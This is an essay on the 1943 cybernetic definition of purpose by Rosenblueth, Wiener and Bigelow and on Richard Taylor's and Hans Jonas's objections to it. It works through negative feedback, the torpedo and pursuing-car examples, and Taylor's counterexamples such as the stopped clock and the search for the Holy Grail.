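# Richard Taylor and Hans Jonas against the cybernetic account of purpose

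## Feedback and the dispute of 1943 to 1953

In the cybernetic account, purpose is a pattern of behaviour that an observer can find in some machines as well as in animals. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow put this account forward in a seven-page essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They relied on what may be called the behavioural criterion, by which one judges whether something has a purpose by watching what it does, regardless of what it is made of.

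Two philosophers rejected the cybernetic account of purpose within ten years. Richard Taylor attacked its definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), and in a second paper he tied purpose to an agent's desires and beliefs. Hans Jonas argued in 1953 that a self-steering machine serves purposes but has none of its own. The dispute centers on an engineering method, negative feedback, and the arguments are hard to follow without some idea of how it works.

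### Negative feedback

Negative feedback is control in which the gap between a system's present state and a reference state drives a correction that shrinks the gap. The usual example, which Wiener (1948) uses in *Cybernetics*, is the household thermostat. The householder sets a temperature, and when the house is colder than that, the thermostat opens a damper or increases the flow of fuel oil. When the house is warmer, it closes the damper or cuts the flow.

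A room at 16 °C with a set point (the chosen temperature) of 20 °C shows how such a loop behaves. The error is the set point minus the present temperature, so it starts at 4 degrees. At each step the controller changes the temperature by k times the error, where k is a fixed number that measures how strongly the equipment reacts. For simplicity, the example has no heat leaking through the walls, and its equipment can cool the room as well as heat it.

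With k = 0.5, the first correction is half of the 4-degree error, so the room warms by 2 degrees to 18. The error is now 2, so the next correction is 1 and the room goes to 19, then to 19.5, and gradually settles at 20. With k = 2.5, the first correction is 10 degrees, which takes the room to 26. That is 6 degrees too warm, so the controller takes away 15 and the room drops to 11. The room is now 9 degrees too cold, so the controller adds 22.5 and the room reaches 33.5.

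The general rule is short. If T is the temperature and e the error, then

T(next) = T + k × e, and therefore e(next) = (1 − k) × e.

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − k. The error shrinks toward zero when k is between 0 and 2 and grows without limit when k is larger than 2.

| k | Temperature at successive steps (°C) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16, 18, 19, 19.5 | Approaches 20 from below |
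| 1.5 | 16, 22, 19, 20.5 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 2 | 16, 24, 16, 24 | Swings for ever by the same amount |
| 2.5 | 16, 26, 11, 33.5 | Overshoots more widely each time |

The four rooms have the same kind of loop, in which the correction always points towards 20 and only its size differs. Real equipment also fails this way. Wiener remarks that a badly designed thermostat can send a house into violent oscillations, and he describes a ship's steering engine that reacts too abruptly, swings the rudder past its mark, swings it back even further and finally breaks down. Engineers call this oscillation "hunting". Delay between the error and the correction makes it more likely, and damping, which takes some of the force out of the correction, cures it.

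In positive feedback, the returned signal adds to what the system is already doing, as when a microphone stands too near its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that engineers use the word "feed-back" for both positive and negative feedback, and say that they themselves mean only the negative kind, in which the remaining error controls the behaviour.

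Feedback control long predates 1943. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, traces it to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC. He needed a constant water level to drive a clock, and used a device that admits water when the level falls, much as a modern toilet cistern does. James Watt's governor of 1788 kept the speed of a steam engine steady. Two metal balls spin on a shaft. If the engine runs too fast, they fly outwards and work a valve that reduces the steam, and if it slows, they drop and let more in. By the 1940s engineers used the word "servo-mechanisms" for machines that correct their own course by negative feedback.

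Every cause in the loop lies in the present or the past. The room warms up because of the dial's setting and the thermometer's reading, both of which exist now. The room's future state, at 20 °C, is not one of the causes.

### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin by treating whatever they study as an object with an output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and an input, meaning any outside event that modifies it. They deliberately leave its internal structure to a different kind of inquiry, which they call functional. They define behaviour as "any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings". They admit that this covers nearly everything that moves, so they narrow it by a series of divisions, each splitting one branch of the previous division.

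The first division is between active and passive behaviour, based on where the energy comes from. In active behaviour the object itself supplies the energy of its output, perhaps from a store it filled earlier. A thrown stone is passive, since all its energy came from the throw. More surprisingly, a soaring bird is also passive, because although it steers, the energy it controls stays in the air around it.

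Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. Most of the later argument depends on the definition of purposeful behaviour, which is behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". By a goal they mean a "final condition" that brings the object into a definite correlation with something else. The correlation can be spatial or temporal, and the other thing can be an object or an event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition, but a roulette wheel does not, because its makers designed it to favour no outcome.

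"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) rejects as untenable the view that all machines are purposeful. A clock has a designer who had a purpose, and it runs in perfect order, but its movement does not strive towards any final condition. A gun is useful for definite ends, but someone can fire it at random, so attaining a goal is no part of how the gun itself performs. The paper calls the torpedo, by contrast, "intrinsically" purposeful. It therefore separated the purpose of the maker or user from the purpose of the machine ten years before Jonas made a similar distinction and drew the line elsewhere.

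Purposeful behaviour divides further into feedback, or "teleological", behaviour and non-feedback, or "non-teleological", behaviour. In feedback behaviour, signals from the goal keep modifying the behaviour while it is going on, as when a machine steers towards a moving light by the direction and intensity of the light it receives. In non-feedback behaviour, no such signals arrive once the movement has begun. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that a nerve impulse would hardly have time to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles before the strike is over. A machine that is insensitive to light but set to run into a luminous object also belongs to this class.

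"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", which seems to contradict its own example of the snake, whose strike is purposeful but not guided by feedback. The next sentence partly resolves this by requiring only that some signal from the goal arrive at some time to direct the behaviour. The snake has to see the frog before it strikes, even though it receives no further signal during the strike. But this reading stretches "feedback" to cover a single glance beforehand, which is much less than the loop in the heated room. The phrase "signals from the goal" is also loose. The torpedo takes its bearings from a target in the water, whereas the thermostat compares the room's temperature with a setting inside its own casing and receives no signal from its goal, a room at 20 °C.

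The last division is between predictive and non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba follows a source, but there is no evidence that it anticipates where a moving source will be. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. This is first-order prediction, because the cat has one path to foresee. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow takes a still higher order. The senses also limit prediction. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because scent gives it information only about space, and prediction also requires information about time. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that part of the difference between human beings and other mammals may be how many orders of prediction their nervous systems allow.

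Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow acknowledge that other schemes are possible. Each of their divisions picks out one feature that interested them and leaves everything else in an undefined group. One could just as well sort behaviour into linear and non-linear, or continuous and discontinuous. They chose this scheme partly because it gives purpose and teleology a place in science again, and partly because its categories apply to both organisms and machines.

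Rosenblueth and colleagues gave "purposeful" and "teleological" narrower meanings in 1943 than the words have elsewhere. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, and they called purposeful behaviour teleological if negative feedback controls it. Older writers had often tied teleology to final causes, the idea that an end still in the future somehow brings about the steps that lead to it. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that this idea had discredited teleology, and that scientists had then thrown out the useful concept of purpose along with it. Their own definition drops the future cause, and teleological behaviour in their sense can be fully deterministic, like that of the heated room.

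### The authors and the order of events

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recounts that he met Rosenblueth at a monthly dinner in Vanderbilt Hall, where someone read a paper on scientific method and the others criticized it thoroughly. Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist, ran the dinners and worked at Harvard Medical School with Walter Cannon, who studied how the body regulates itself. Wiener and Rosenblueth wanted to work together for years before the war gave them a subject, and that work led to the 1943 paper.

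Aeroplanes had become so fast, compared with the shells fired at them, that an anti-aircraft gunner had to aim at the place where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Wiener and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, set out to predict a plane's curved flight path from its past course and to build apparatus that could do it. A gun-pointer was usually part of the fire-control system, and the plane had a pilot, who under the strain of combat was likely to fall back on the movements of his training. Wiener and Bigelow therefore needed to describe human action in the same mathematics as the machinery. They concluded that feedback was an extremely important factor in voluntary movement. A man who picks up a pencil wills to pick it up, rather than commanding one muscle after another, and the amount by which he has not yet done so decreases at each stage.

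If that was right, there ought to be a human counterpart of the room with k = 2.5. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether he knew of a disease in which a patient reaches for something, overshoots, and oscillates uncontrollably. He immediately named purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. The patient shows no tremor at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears his mouth, and the water spills. Wiener called this a "most significant confirmation". The symptom strikingly resembles a known engineering fault, and Wiener and Bigelow described it before Rosenblueth told them of the disease, which counts in favour of their idea. But nobody had measured a feedback circuit in such a patient, and in print the three men only "venture to suggest" that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement.

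*The Engineering of Purpose* credits Wiener and Bigelow with developing negative-feedback systems for aiming the guns, but by Wiener's own account the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved flight, and the government used the principles for smoothing data and in related work. The general idea spread much further. Rosenblueth presented it in 1942 at a New York meeting on the nervous system sponsored by the Josiah Macy Foundation, and the paper came out in *Philosophy of Science* in January 1943. A series of Macy conferences on feedback in biological and social systems ran from 1946 to 1953. In the summer of 1947 Wiener's circle chose the name "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman, for the whole field of control and communication in animals and machines, and Wiener's book of that title followed in 1948. The anthropologist Margaret Mead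 later called the 1943 article "the first great paper on cybernetics", as Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact* records.

In 1950 Richard Taylor, a philosopher then at Brown University, criticised a short essay from 1943. He opens by observing that its suggestions had acquired a significance "not wholly apparent" when it first appeared, and he points to the attention that Wiener's book was getting among scientists and lay readers. He also quotes Wiener's description of the essay as a statement of programme for a large body of experimental work. The essay's influence now made it worth exposing any confusion about purpose on which that programme rested.

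The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's paper (from page 310), a reply (from page 318) and Taylor's rejoinder (from page 327). Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) wrote the reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, without Bigelow. They begin with some irritation, listing the things Taylor had criticised, among them their definition of behaviour and their use of the word "correlation", and adding that there seems to be little in the 1943 paper that he does not object to. They also complain that he offered no account of purpose himself. Taylor gave one in his rejoinder, the desire-belief account, on which behaviour is purposeful only if the agent desires some outcome and believes that the behaviour will bring it about.

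In 1950 Taylor also pointed to a precedent in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), where the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry discussed the steam governor and the thermostat as real cases of a mechanism that offsets disturbances and so maintains a constant state. Perry thought it was not essential to such mechanisms that human beings had designed them. He saw no absolute ground for refusing to call their behaviour purposive, but he called it automatic and preferred to reserve the word "purpose" for adjustment that is "plastic or modifiable".

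Jonas came to the subject independently of Taylor. He lived from 1903 to 1993 and made his name with work on Gnosticism, a religious current of late antiquity, and on ethics and technology, according to the biographical note to his *On the Responsibility of the Philosopher and the Artist* (2020). He gave his talk on cybernetics on 14 January 1953 at the New School for Social Research in New York, where he was later a professor from 1955 to 1976, and published it that summer. The essay cites the 1943 paper but not the exchange of 1950. Taylor objected that the cyberneticians had left out desire and belief, while Jonas objected that they had left out need, the dependence of a living thing on constantly renewing itself. A defence of the 1943 paper that answers one objection may not answer the other.

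## The cybernetic case for reading purpose from behaviour

In 1943 the word "purpose" was out of favour in science, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted to restore it because they thought physiology needed it. They argued that someone who decides to drink a glass of water, like Wiener's man with the pencil, selects "a specific purpose, not a specific movement". In their view this explains why physiologists had made so little progress with voluntary action. An experimenter who stimulates the motor region of the brain activates the pathways that lead to the muscles but does not activate a purpose, so the resulting movement is not voluntary.

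Ernst von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, cites an observation by Gerd Sommerhoff that makes a similar point about animals. A rat that has learned the way through a maze to a food box will swim to the food if an experimenter floods the maze and puts the rat in at the entrance. Swimming takes different movements from running, so the rat cannot have learned only a fixed chain of movements. A scientist who recorded only muscle contractions would miss what the two performances have in common, which is their goal. This is a good reason to keep the concept of purpose in the study of animals, but extending it to machines requires a further argument.

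### A torpedo, a gun and a clock

Rosenblueth and colleagues make that argument by comparing machines. If every machine had a purpose, the word would add nothing to the description of any of them, and they give the gun and the clock as examples of machines that have none. An observer who had never seen inside a gun, a clock or a target-seeking torpedo could pick out the torpedo after a few trials. The torpedo turns whenever the ship it is heading for changes course. A shell from a gun keeps to the path set by the barrel and the charge, and the hands of a clock go round at the same rate, whatever the ship does.

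The 1943 essay describes no such trials, but they follow from its account of feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues consider movement guided by continuous feedback more effective than unguided movement, particularly when the goal is not stationary, and a moving goal also makes the guidance visible. Starting from behaviour is attractive because people can easily agree on whether a torpedo turned, even though they may disagree endlessly about whether it wants to hit the ship.

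### Purpose without a cause in the future

The philosopher Ernest Nagel later restated the old objection to final causes in a passage that von Glasersfeld quotes. He called the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization" a kind of superstition. The cybernetic definition does not depend on that belief, as a torpedo that misses shows. The hit never happens, so it cannot have caused anything, yet the torpedo steered in the same way as one that hits. At each moment, the signal then arriving turned its rudder. Von Glasersfeld makes the same point about people. Someone looking for misplaced car keys knows what he wants, and past experience guides him rather than a future event.

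Rosenblueth and colleagues go further and call purposefulness, as they define it, "quite independent of causality, initial or final". A determinist can consistently accept this definition, since earlier causes can determine a torpedo's path as fully as a shell's.

Later defenders often speak of circular causation. *The Engineering of Purpose* gives the example of a lavatory cistern, in which the open valve lets in water, the water lifts a float and the float closes the valve, so that in a sense the valve closes itself. The neuroscientist Henry Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, argues that linear causation "does not apply to any control system with negative feedback", and that organisms are collections of such systems. Yin has a point, because the temperature of a heated room and the heating keep altering each other, so one cannot call the temperature the cause and the heating its effect.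 But the loop is still an ordinary chain of causes when its steps are laid out in time, and the argument of 1943 requires only such a chain.

### One method for animals and machines

The historian of science Andrew Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the 1943 essay "erased the difference between machines, animals, and, indeed, humans". This is true of its treatment of behaviour, but Rosenblueth and colleagues also say that a study of inner structure "reveals deep differences". Organisms consist mainly of colloids, with large, complex protein molecules, while machines are chiefly metal. Electricity is mainly a flow of electrons in machines and usually a movement of ions in organisms. Machines achieve their range by working fast, and organisms by having many parts that work at the same time. The fastest nerve fibres carry only about a thousand impulses a second, while machines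 of the day readily reached a million. A television receiver resembles a retina with a single cone, building up the picture one point at a time at about 20 million points a second, whereas the human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods.

In their view, a scientist can analyse the behaviour of animals and machines in the same way despite these differences of structure. The broad classes of behaviour are the same in both, although some narrow classes occur only in one or the other. No machine of 1943 could write a Sanskrit-Mandarin dictionary, while some machines could roll on wheels or generate short radio waves, which no known animal can do. An engineer who wanted a robot that behaved roughly like an animal would build it from metal and vacuum tubes. It could easily be faster and stronger than the animal, but its learning and memory would be rudimentary. They accept that engineers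 might one day imitate the animal's structure as well, but remark that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow draw a conditional conclusion in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943). Scientists at present study organisms and machines by similar methods, they argue, but whether they always should may depend on whether either group has some unique characteristic. "Such qualitative differences have not appeared so far," they write. The strength of this argument depends on where people had looked. The behaviouristic method examines only inputs and outputs, so it would miss any difference that appeared in neither. Taylor and Jonas each later proposed a difference between organisms and machines, and the wording of the 1943 paper allows for one.

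### The spilled glass

The comparison also led to the medical hypothesis about the cerebellum. Rosenblueth and colleagues liken the patient who spills his water to a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots by more and more until it misses the light. They explain that feedback with too little damping can become positive instead of negative at certain frequencies of oscillation.

A small calculation shows how a correction can turn into its opposite. A machine has been standing 10 metres to the left of a stationary light. As in the example of the heated room, it corrects by k times its error, with k = 1.5. One version of the machine acts on its present error. The other acts on the error of one step earlier, because its signals arrive late, so that

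e(next) = e(now) − k × e(one step before).

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error without delay (metres) | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Error with delay (metres) | 10 | −5 | −20 | −12.5 | 17.5 | 36.25 |

A minus sign means the machine is to the right of the light. At step 1 both machines are 5 metres too far to the right. The machine without the delay then moves back to the left. The delayed machine is still acting on the old reading of 10 metres to the left, so it moves another 15 metres to the right and ends up 20 metres too far to the right. Its correction has added to the error, and within a few more steps it is further from the light than when it started.

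In the patient's case, Rosenblueth and colleagues infer a shared kind of mechanism from a shared pattern of failure, and from that mechanism they infer that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement. Both steps are open to doubt. Growing oscillation can come from a delay, too strong a correction or a lack of damping, and the pattern alone does not show which is at work in the patient. Damage to a part of the brain can also upset a process that is not that part's main function. Still, physiologists could test the hypothesis, and someone who described the patient's movement muscle by muscle would have had little reason to propose it.

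The patient also helps clarify what the definition of purpose covers. He does not manage to drink, and in the essay's words "the purpose will not be fulfilled", so the essay does not equate a man's purpose with whatever result his movements have. An onlooker can still tell what he is trying to do, because his hand keeps moving towards his mouth. Jonas later used the same tremor to argue against the essay.

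### The pursuing car

By 1950 the cyberneticians had to justify judging purpose by behaviour. Rosenblueth and Wiener argued that science can use the notion of purpose only if people can recognise a purpose from the act, rather than from the nature of whatever performs it. Wiener had held a more general version of this view for years. In *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled*, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles (1999) quotes a 1936 paper in which he calls a proposition "nugatory", or worthless, if no one can translate it into a statement about something observable. On that view, it would be empty to claim that a purpose existed if it made no difference to anything observable.

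Rosenblueth and Wiener illustrate their condition with a car, in a passage used as an epigraph to *The Engineering of Purpose*. The car follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". Either a human being drives it or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it, and Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference this will make to our analysis of the car's behaviour.

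If the man steps to the left, he is no longer straight ahead of the car. The driver sees this and turns the wheel until the man is straight ahead again. In the car without a driver, a sensor measures the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the man, and a motor turns the wheel to reduce it. If the man doubles back, both cars turn round. A witness on the pavement sees the same pursuit in each case and expects the same next move. He could describe both cars with the same equation, in which that angle is the error. If he learned afterwards that one car was empty, he would not have to withdraw any of his predictions.

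This is a strong argument about evidence. People who watch a stranger's car have only its movements to go by, and they judge the driver's intentions well enough to get out of the way. It would be strange if the same evidence became worthless once the driver's seat was empty. One objection is that a driver could recognise the man as his brother and brake, which the instruments would not do. A defender of the behavioural criterion can accept this difference in behaviour as a sign that the driver has purposes the instruments lack. Detecting the difference requires longer observation, but not a different kind of evidence.

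The example is weaker on the question of who or what has the purpose. When there is a driver, most people would say the purpose is his and the car is his weapon. When there is no driver, they could ascribe the purpose to the car or to the person who built it and sent it out, and the car would take the same path either way. A critic can therefore agree that the same analysis of the pursuit applies with or without a driver and still deny that the empty car has a purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener can answer that this denial has no place in science, but only by appealing to the condition the critic disputes.

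### "May be interpreted" and "intrinsically purposeful"

The cybernetic view also has internal difficulties. Rosenblueth and colleagues define purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and on the next page they call some machines "intrinsically purposeful". The definition makes purpose depend on how an observer may interpret the behaviour, but "intrinsically" implies that purpose belongs to the machine itself.

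They saw part of the problem, conceding that a reader might find the words "may be interpreted" too vague to be of use. They even call their own definition "operationally largely meaningless", but they keep the concept of purpose because they find it useful. They argue in defence that the purpose of a voluntary act is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". However, they base the concept on the awareness of voluntary activity, and a person is aware in this way only of his own acts. Observing only inputs and outputs gives no access to that awareness, and nobody supposes that a torpedo has it.

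One can reconcile the two phrases by taking "may be interpreted" to mean that the behaviour supports the interpretation. A road sign is legible only to someone who can read, but whether a particular sign is legible depends on the sign. Likewise, the torpedo's turns would support the description "heading for the ship" even if nobody were watching. This reading needs a criterion for when behaviour supports such a description. The best one in the 1943 paper is negative feedback, in which the error controls the behaviour. But the paper defines the error as the distance from "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so the criterion again depends on an observer's interpretation.

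Looking inside the machine makes it possible to do without the observer. A thermostat's set point is a physical setting in its casing, whether or not anyone regards it as a goal. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), William Powers listed the failure to describe control "from the behaving system's point of view" among four blunders that he blamed for delaying the revolution cybernetics had seemed to promise in psychology. This favours calling a machine "intrinsically" purposeful over saying that its behaviour "may be interpreted" as purposeful. But Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had chosen a method that left out the inside of the object. Cybernetics never quite decided between the two approaches. According to *N. Katherine Hayles*, an outline of her account, it alternated between a form that left out inner mechanism and a form that treated information flow and negative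 feedback as elements of structure. *The Things We Do* points out that the index of Wiener's 1948 book has "purpose" only in the entry for purpose tremor, and readers still lacked a clear account of how a system represents a purpose and where the purpose comes from.

The condition Rosenblueth and Wiener laid down in 1950 only partly resolves this difficulty. If people can recognise a purpose, there must be something there to recognise, which is a stronger claim than "may be interpreted". The condition also excludes any reading of "intrinsically" that depends on what the machine is made of. But it gives no way to tell a correct recognition from a mistaken one, and the example of the pursuing car does not provide one, because the car's purpose is "clear" from the start.

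### Purposeful behaviour without feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues also say that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, but then allow a kind without it. The snake just about meets this requirement because it glances at the frog. The machine that is insensitive to light but set to run into a luminous object does not meet it. The person who aimed the machine saw the light, but the machine itself never receives a signal from the object.

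If the aimer's glance counts as the signal from the goal, then the purposeful system is the person together with the machine. An aimed gun should then qualify too, because a marksman looks at his target before he fires. But Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that a gun is purposeful, because someone can fire it at random. Someone can also start the light-blind machine at random, and like a bullet, it does not steer itself afterwards.

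Their treatment of the snake raises a related problem of method. They argue that the strike has no feedback because nerve impulses are too slow, but the speed of nerve impulses is a fact about the inside of the snake. A strict behaviourist would have to move the frog just after the strike began and see whether the snake changed course.

A defender could keep the feedback requirement by looking at behaviour over a longer period. A snake that misses and strikes again from a better position has corrected its error between the two strikes, even if it could not do so during either of them. The snake then still counts as purposeful, but the light-blind machine does not, because it never corrects anything. Alternatively, the defender could drop the requirement and allow purposeful behaviour without feedback. This agrees better with the end of the essay, which reserves the word "teleological" for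 purposeful reactions that the error controls. But then only the words "may be interpreted" separate the light-blind machine from the gun, and the essay had already admitted that these words are vague.

The 1950 argument does not remove this difficulty. Both versions of the pursuing car receive signals from the man all along the road, so the example has no bearing on purposeful behaviour without feedback. Requiring that people be able to recognise purpose from the act makes the light-blind machine, if anything, harder to defend as purposeful. A witness who saw it hit a lamp once could not tell whether someone had aimed it or it had hit by chance. If he moved the lamp and restarted the machine from the same place, it would run to where the lamp had been.

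## Taylor's case against the cybernetic definition

In his criticism of October 1950, Taylor exploits the looseness of the words "may be interpreted". His charge is wider than the complaint that the cyberneticians call any feedback purposive. He notes that the essay's feedback class, the "teleological", is narrower than its purposeful class, and he attacks both.

Taylor argued that the broad class excludes nothing, because an observer may interpret any process as directed to the state in which it happens to end. He objected to the feedback class on the grounds that people often pursue things that do not exist and so cannot send signals. He also doubted that anyone could name a machine's goal without referring to human goals. The cyberneticians can exclude unwanted cases by requiring feedback, but then they have to answer the objections to feedback.

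### Behaviour, correlation and final conditions

Some of Taylor's criticisms concern single words. The 1943 essay defines behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Taylor remarks in a footnote that by this definition a static object behaves when the things around it move. A boulder in a river, for example, changes its position with respect to every branch that floats past.

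The 1943 essay already contained two possible answers to Taylor's footnote. First, it also describes behaviour as any modification of an object that is detectable from outside, and a passing branch does not modify the boulder. Rózsahegyi (1969) takes this phrase as the definition in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian article on the cybernetic idea of an inner goal. Second, even if the boulder does behave, it supplies no energy of its own, so its behaviour is passive and cannot be purposeful. The footnote therefore identifies a careless sentence but does not undermine the account of purpose.

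Taylor points out that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow use the word "correlation" only once in their essay, where they call a goal a final condition of "definite correlation" with something else, and that they never define it. In the general sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. In the more precise sense, the relation is constant between kinds of things, such as mental states and brain processes or the two hands of a clock. Taylor thinks they meant the general sense, and adds that the precise one would not change their argument.

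The choice between the general and precise senses of "correlation" matters more than Taylor allows. In the general sense, every object is always correlated with every other. A parked car 40 metres from the town hall, for example, has a definite spatial correlation with it. In the precise sense, a goal would have to be something that a kind of behaviour regularly reaches. A torpedo that hits its target in nine runs out of ten would meet this condition, but a stray bullet that breaks a bottle once would not. This stricter reading would have helped the cyberneticians against Taylor's main examples. But it would also have conflicted with their view that a patient with purpose tremor has the purpose of drinking, since he regularly fails to drink.

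According to the summary that opens Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, Taylor also attacked the statement that a system may reach a "final condition". The phrase fits a torpedo, whose run ends when it explodes, but it fits a thermostat poorly, since the room soon begins to cool after reaching 20 °C and the thermostat keeps working. A cat may catch a mouse, eat it and then sleep, and which of these conditions counts as final depends on when the observer stops watching. The cyberneticians could drop the word "final" and speak of a condition to which the system returns after a disturbance, which describes the heated room better than their own definition does.

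The same summary mentions a quarrel over "the vague as opposed to the general". A vague word has an unclear boundary. "Tall" is vague because no exact height makes a person tall, yet many people are clearly not tall. A general word covers a great deal, as "physical object" covers both pebbles and planets, but its boundary can still be sharp. The 1943 essay conceded that its definition of purpose might look vague, which is a mild fault, because a vague definition still excludes some clear cases. If Taylor is right that any process fits the definition, it excludes none, and the essay conceded too little.

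### The clock that stops at midnight

Later scholarship on the dispute reports two of Taylor's examples. In one, somebody adds a weight to a roulette wheel, which then favours certain outcomes. In the other, a clock happens to break down at midnight on the first of January, and so reaches a definite correlation in time with the start of the year. Taken literally, the definition makes both purposeful, although the 1943 essay had used roulette wheels and clocks to illustrate the lack of purpose.

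The cyberneticians could try to exclude the weighted wheel on the ground that its energy comes from the croupier's push, which makes its behaviour passive and therefore not purposeful. But a fair wheel is also pushed, and they had not excluded it on that ground. If someone fitted the weighted wheel with a motor, its behaviour would be active and Taylor's objection would return.

The clock is the better example because its own spring drives it, so nobody can dismiss it as passive. Yet no one supposes that its movement through December was directed at reaching midnight on New Year's Eve.

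Rózsahegyi illustrates the cybernetic answer with a wall clock that stops at eleven. The final position of the hands is not the clock's goal, because it does not help explain how the clock ran before it stopped. On her account of the cyberneticists' view, a final condition is a goal only if it is part of how the behaviour is organised, so that nobody can analyse the behaviour properly without mentioning it. Negative feedback makes the final condition part of that organisation.

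If someone holds the clock's pendulum still for ten minutes on 31 December, the clock does not speed up afterwards to make up the time, so it fails the test of feedback even if its last moment coincides with the new year.

The answer excludes the clock only by requiring feedback for all purposeful behavior, and the machine in the 1943 essay that cannot sense light then has no better claim to a purpose than the clock has. Taylor did not withdraw the objection in his rejoinder. In a footnote there, he credits C. A. Mace with a cogent argument, published in 1935, that any state that actually results can plausibly be chosen as the goal of an apparently teleological process.

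### Naming a machine's goal

Even if a machine corrects itself by feedback, someone still has to say what its goal is. In his rejoinder, Taylor recalls that his first paper raised difficulties about identifying the goal of any inanimate process without tacitly introducing human purposes. For example, the navy wants the torpedo to destroy the ship, though it would be natural to call this the torpedo's own aim. The torpedo would steer in exactly the same way with a dummy warhead on a practice run, so an observer who describes it as trying to sink the ship is relying on what he knows about wars.

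Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that human aims were irrelevant, and named the goals of several machines without mentioning such aims. As Rózsahegyi reports, they said that the goal of a torpedo with acoustic steering is the source of the sound that guides it. The goal of a light-seeking machine is the light, and the goal of a mechanical dog that chases a rabbit is the rabbit. They added that goals can be positive or negative, since a light-sensitive machine may avoid the light instead of seeking it.

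This reply is consistent, although it gives the torpedo a more modest goal than most people would. A ship can tow a noise-maker behind it to draw such torpedoes away. If a torpedo hits the noise-maker, the navy that fired it records a miss, but on Rosenblueth and Wiener's description the torpedo has reached its goal.

A more awkward consequence is that "goal" has changed its meaning, from a final condition in the definition to an object in these examples. The philosopher Israel Scheffler later argued, in a passage that Rózsahegyi discusses, that the change was unavoidable. A final condition comes after the behaviour, so it cannot send the signals that guide it. Whatever sends them must exist during the behaviour, which makes it an object such as the lamp or the ship.

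Rózsahegyi thinks that the object alone cannot be the goal either. A light-seeking machine and a light-avoiding machine can receive the same signals from the same lamp and do opposite things. The goal therefore has to be a relation between the machine and the lamp, and the machine's internal structure determines which relation it is. She moves closer to Taylor when she adds that the machine has that structure because people designed it, with the final relation in mind before they built it. She thinks a full explanation of why the machine has this goal rather than another must refer to its designers.

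But she also grants the cyberneticians that referring to human aims is not enough. A hunting rifle also serves human aims, but it does not respond to its target as the torpedo does, and one can describe this difference without referring to anyone's intentions.

Taylor's objection therefore succeeds against the description "trying to sink the ship" but is weaker against "reducing its distance from the sound". An observer can establish the second description by moving the source of the sound, but this does not show that the reduced distance should be called a goal rather than simply an effect.

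The philosopher C. J. Ducasse had already made this complaint in 1926, in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*. He discussed a water tank that refills itself using a ball float, as a toilet cistern does. Some writers had treated such processes as purposive because the disturbance brings about its own correction. Ducasse replied that "automatism is one thing and purposiveness another". He thought people call the restored level an "end" only because they have an interest in it and want it to occur. Taylor similarly observed in his rejoinder that Stevenson Smith had described many self-adjusting processes in a 1914 paper without connecting them with purpose.

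### Searching for what is not there

Rosenblueth and colleagues require some signal from the goal to direct purposeful behaviour. Taylor's strongest objection, the case of the missing goal-object, is that people search for things that do not exist, and such things cannot send signals. His example, according to later scholarship, was the Holy Grail. King Arthur's knights clearly had a purpose in searching for it, but no signal from the Grail can have reached them.

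Perry had noticed the same difficulty in 1918. He observed that a person can hunt for a pin even when there is none to find, and that the person is not hunting for any particular pin. He compared the pin to a hypothetical key that would fit a certain lock if the key existed. His example adds to that of the Grail because the difficulty remains even when the room is full of pins. Any of them would satisfy the searcher, so none of them is the one object from which the guiding signals must come.

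The goals that Rosenblueth and Wiener named in their reply do not help here, because a sound source, a lamp and a rabbit all exist while the machine pursues them. A better answer is that a search can use feedback without any signal from the thing sought. A searcher who opens a drawer and sees no pin learns that he has not yet succeeded, so he tries the next drawer. To do this, he needs a standard of success to compare with what he sees. That standard has to be in him, as the set point of a thermostat is in its casing.

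The cyberneticians can therefore keep feedback if they give up the idea that the signals come from the goal. But they would also have to give up their 1950 condition that people can recognise a purpose from the act alone, because a standard inside the searcher is part of his structure. They could reply that behaviour reveals the standard, because the search will stop at the last drawer if someone puts a pin there.

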